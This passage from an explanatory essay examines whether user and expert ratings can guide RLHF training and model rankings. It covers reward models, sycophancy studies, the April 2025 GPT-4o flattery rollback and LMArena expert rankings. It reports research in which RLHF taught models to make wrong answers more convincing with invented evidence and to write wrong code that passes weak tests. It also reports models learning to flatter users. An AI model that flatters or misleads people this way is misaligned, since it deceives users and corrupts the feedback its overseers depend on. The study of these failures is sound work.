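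None of these studies shows how much a label changes experts' ratings. Chakrabarty and colleagues kept every comparison blind and say the effect of disclosure remains an open question. The legal-advice experiments by Schneiders and colleagues give some evidence about laypeople, who were more willing to act on a model's advice when they didn't know its source. To measure the effect on experts, researchers would need to show them the same text with a correct label, a false label and no label.

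Even if a label did lower experts' ratings, that wouldn't have to be prejudice. One writer said that people buy a book expecting "another mind at work on the other side". Such a reader values human authorship in a book, much like readability or theme. In the example above, the expert gave the fine-tuned text C 8.7 and the human text B 7.1. If the expert adds two points for a human author, B rises to 9.1 and overtakes C, although the expert's opinion of the prose hasn't changed. A prejudiced expert would also lower C's score for theme after learning that a machine wrote it. Researchers could distinguish prejudice from a preference for human authors by asking separately how good the writing is and which text the expert would rather read.

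## Whether user ratings can guide the training and ranking of models

Developers collect users' choices between chatbot answers and use them to train and rank models. A user who misses an error can therefore affect the answers that other users get, and a model may rise in a public ranking because its mistakes are hard to spot.

### How a missed error gets into training

Developers usually turn people's choices into training in four steps:

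1. A model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. The developers train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict such choices by giving each answer a score.
4. They adjust the language model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A low detection rate matters in step 2 because the reward model is trained only on which answers people chose. If they chose wrong answers that read well, it will give high scores to answers that read well.

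Suppose a tenant asks about a notice period. One answer gives the wrong period in confident, well-organised prose, and the other gives the right period but hedges and rambles. If raters who spot the error always choose the right answer, and raters who miss it choose the wrong one 80% of the time, the share who choose the wrong answer is 0.8 × (1 − d), where d is the probability that a rater spots the error. For novices who catch one error in ten, that share is 72%.

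The effect on the model depends on how strongly the developers train it towards high scores in step 4. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of RLHF in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The usual kind of reward model sets the difference between two answers' scores to the logarithm of the odds with which people chose one over the other. So at β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 0.72/0.28, or about 2.6. If the model gave that answer 20% of the time before training, its odds rise from 0.25 to 0.64, so the model now gives it 39% of the time.

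| Raters | Detection rate | Choose the wrong answer | Model gives it after training, β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 72% | 39% | 62% |
| Intermediate | 60% | 32% | 11% | 5% |
| Experts | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.2% |

In this example, training makes the wrong answer more common whenever raters catch fewer than 37.5% of such errors. A low detection rate has this effect only if wrong answers also have something people like, such as confidence or agreement. If raters who missed the error chose at random, only 45% of novices would pick the wrong answer, and training would make that answer slightly rarer (17% at β = 1).

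Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models for a bias towards *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or objection, had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with the reward models. Corrections scored higher on average on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it on the others, as the researchers' theory predicts.

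They suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone with a false belief may prefer an answer that shares it. This is still a conjecture, but it would apply whenever people rate their own chats.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured people's detection rates on model outputs from before and after such training. They used two small models that are long out of date. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. The other wrote programs, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could test it. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

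| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted human verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the reward based on Chatbot Arena votes, the detection rate fell from about 53% to 30%. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three set-ups, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. After training, the wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all the tests that an evaluator wrote (three to five). These evaluators could read and program, so the time limit and the difficulty of the tasks probably explain their low detection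 rates better than ignorance does.

Later work disputes how much of this effect would occur under ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model for the reading task wasn't given the passage. Training also cut the passages so short that GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. Because the language model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the language model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

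Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text mattered. They reran only the set-up based on Chatbot Arena votes and didn't repeat the human evaluation. For programming, they found that training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and that a tight limit on length may have encouraged dense code.

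The original numbers are therefore best read as an extreme case, in which the reward model's detection rate was close to zero. They show that training can make wrong answers more convincing to real people, but not how often this happens when the reward model has the information it needs. Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger and say that models in real products have already learned from user feedback to mislead people.

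### The flattering update to GPT-4o

User feedback contributed to a failure in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28, four days after the release started.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It doesn't say how much the ratings contributed, and it suggests that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

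Users' opinions also influenced the decision to release the model. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update, and OpenAI released it for that reason, although some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it later called the release the wrong decision. The testers were experts in how the model should behave, rather than in medicine or law, so their skill with AI revealed a problem that satisfaction scores had not shown.

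User feedback also helped expose the problem. OpenAI watched usage and users' reactions, and within two days of the release it was clear something was wrong. The company still considers thumbs-down ratings useful because they usually mean an answer failed in some way.

### Whether people trust a model that flatters them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people about conflicts with others. Some participants imagined being in a dispute where most people would think they were wrong, and others discussed a real conflict with a chatbot. Participants rated replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that didn't, and trusted the flattering model 6% to 9% more. The replies that took their side also made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to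 make amends. The other replies disapproved of what participants had done, so some of the difference may come from disliking criticism rather than liking flattery.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) also included a model's ordinary behaviour. In the study, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept wrong answers.

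| Version | Accuracy after pressure |
|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Told to flatter mildly | 44.7% |
| Told to flatter strongly | 8.7% |

People gave the most accurate version an average trust rating of 3.73 out of five, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than any other version. But the two flattering versions scored no better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it already agreed with people so often. Naveed and Fain didn't vary tone and agreement separately, so the accurate version may have lost points for being blunt. Their policy discussions had no answer key, so the result doesn't show that people prefer false answers to true ones.

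Heavy flattery can put people off. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), neutral or mildly supportive replies were rated higher than critical ones, but ratings fell when the replies became sycophantic. Riva and colleagues describe a 1,500-person experiment on economic decisions in which making a model more sycophantic lowered its perceived usefulness.

The question researchers ask users also affects the ratings. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were not significantly more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A developer who asks which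 chatbot people want to keep using may therefore reward something other than usefulness.

None of these experiments compared experts with novices. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied only novices debugging machine-learning code. They did worse with a highly sycophantic model, but most said they hadn't noticed the sycophancy, so they were unlikely to have rated the model lower for it.

### Why ordinary users' ratings still matter

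Most chatbots serve ordinary users, who know things that experts don't. A tenant asking how to give notice, for example, knows whether the answer fits their situation and whether they can follow it. A correct explanation that they can't understand won't help them give notice on time, so clarity is part of an answer's quality.

Many votes can also make up for low detection rates if people's mistakes are random. In the notice-period example, if the novices who miss the error choose at random, 45% of all novices pick the wrong answer. With 1,000 votes, the right answer would almost certainly win. But if those who miss the error usually prefer the wrong answer because it is more fluent, 72% of all novices pick it, and more votes make it more likely to win. Developers therefore need to know whether the errors users miss tend to come in attractive answers, which they can find out by having experts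 check a small sample.

Replacing users with experts would not remove this problem. For *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians ask their own questions and choose between two models' answers. About a third of the reasons clinicians gave for their choices concerned depth and detail, and only about a fifth concerned accuracy. They may have mentioned accuracy less often because they thought both answers were accurate, and they gave reasons for only 153 of the 1,571 votes.

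*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. The model that clinicians preferred most got a failing score for harmlessness in 18% of ratings, compared with 7% for the model they ranked second from last. A model's popularity and its rate of harmful answers were almost unrelated according to the figures in the paper's table (a correlation of about −0.06), but a graph in the paper gives −0.61. The models also answered different mixes of questions, so the failure rates don't show which model is safest.

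These clinicians sometimes chose an answer they had scored as less safe, so they must have noticed the problem and given more weight to something else. Differences in length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of their choices than differences in accuracy and harmlessness did.

### How rankings change when experts vote

The best-known public ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputation shouldn't affect it.

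LMArena also has an expert ranking, based on the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the expert and general rankings of 139 models in December 2025. Grok 4.1 was 5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 in the general ranking but 105 points behind in the expert one. On the usual scale for such scores, Opus would win about 49% of the votes that aren't ties against Grok overall, and about 65% on expert prompts. This shift was unusually large. The median change from the general to the expert ranking was a gain of 15 points for models that reason before answering and a loss of 9 points for other models.

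Small changes at the top of such a ranking mean little. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. A 105-point gap is much harder to dismiss. But the expert ranking uses different questions as well as different voters, so Opus may have gained because it was better at hard problems, rather than because experts are better judges.

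Experts' rankings can also differ. GPT-4o came third of 12 models in MedArena and last of 12 in the ranking by Elhassan and colleagues, although clinicians voted in both. The two rankings compared GPT-4o with different models and used different questions. Elhassan and colleagues had tested it on heart tracings, which all the models that could read images handled very poorly.

The fiction experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues gives cleaner evidence, because experts and general readers judged the same passages. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o did slightly better than Claude against human writers when general readers voted, but less than half as well as Claude when experts voted. The ranking of the two models therefore depended on who voted, at least for fiction by models that are now old.

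### What developers can do about rater error

Expert raters make the largest difference in the notice-period example, but they are slow and expensive to recruit. MedArena gathered 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians over about eight months, while Chatbot Arena has collected well over a million votes. Experts also miss errors and reject right answers, so paying for them makes most sense in subjects where they can check answers against a reliable standard.

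**Weighted votes.** Developers could keep everyone's votes and count those of experts more heavily. In the example, experts must hold more than about 34% of the total weight for the right answer to receive most of it. If 7% of voters are experts, roughly the share that Palta and colleagues estimated for Copilot, each expert's vote must count about seven times as much as a non-expert's.

Giving experts' votes more weight would be easy if developers knew who the experts were. But *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) notes that LMArena's voters are anonymous and that its released data contains no demographic details. Scale Labs, which runs a similar comparison service, has linked 108,176 prompts to users' professions with the help of their résumés. Even so, a user's profession is only a rough guide to expertise, since a pharmacist's vote on tenancy law deserves no extra weight.

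With a written rubric, raters score accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities separately. Elhassan and colleagues used these scores to correct their ranking, reversing a clinician's vote when the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher for accuracy or harmlessness. Rubrics take more work, and their dataset has about 14 scores for every choice. The corrected ranking follows the clinicians' safety scores more closely, but partly because those same scores determined which votes were reversed. Rubrics also can't help novices score errors they don't notice.

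If developers know that raters favour agreement, they can subtract points from answers that endorse a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic, and cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Such a penalty requires a program that reliably recognises agreement, which is difficult when an answer only implies it.

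A second model can point out possible errors before a person votes, at very little cost per answer, but it is unclear how much this helps. The AI judge in the teaching-video experiment caught an error about DNA that all 12 raters had accepted, but the novices who had AI check their data analysis still missed the label leakage. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors, where raters need it most.

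For code and formal mathematics, a program can supply the reward, so people don't have to rate each answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of simulated human approval, their models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. But the check has to be thorough. Their programming problems came with 34 tests on average, and training on only the two simplest produced wrong programs that looked right.

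Good tests take a lot of work to write, and many questions have none. A developer could still ask the tenant whether the answer was clear and fitted their situation, and ask a housing lawyer whether the notice period was right.
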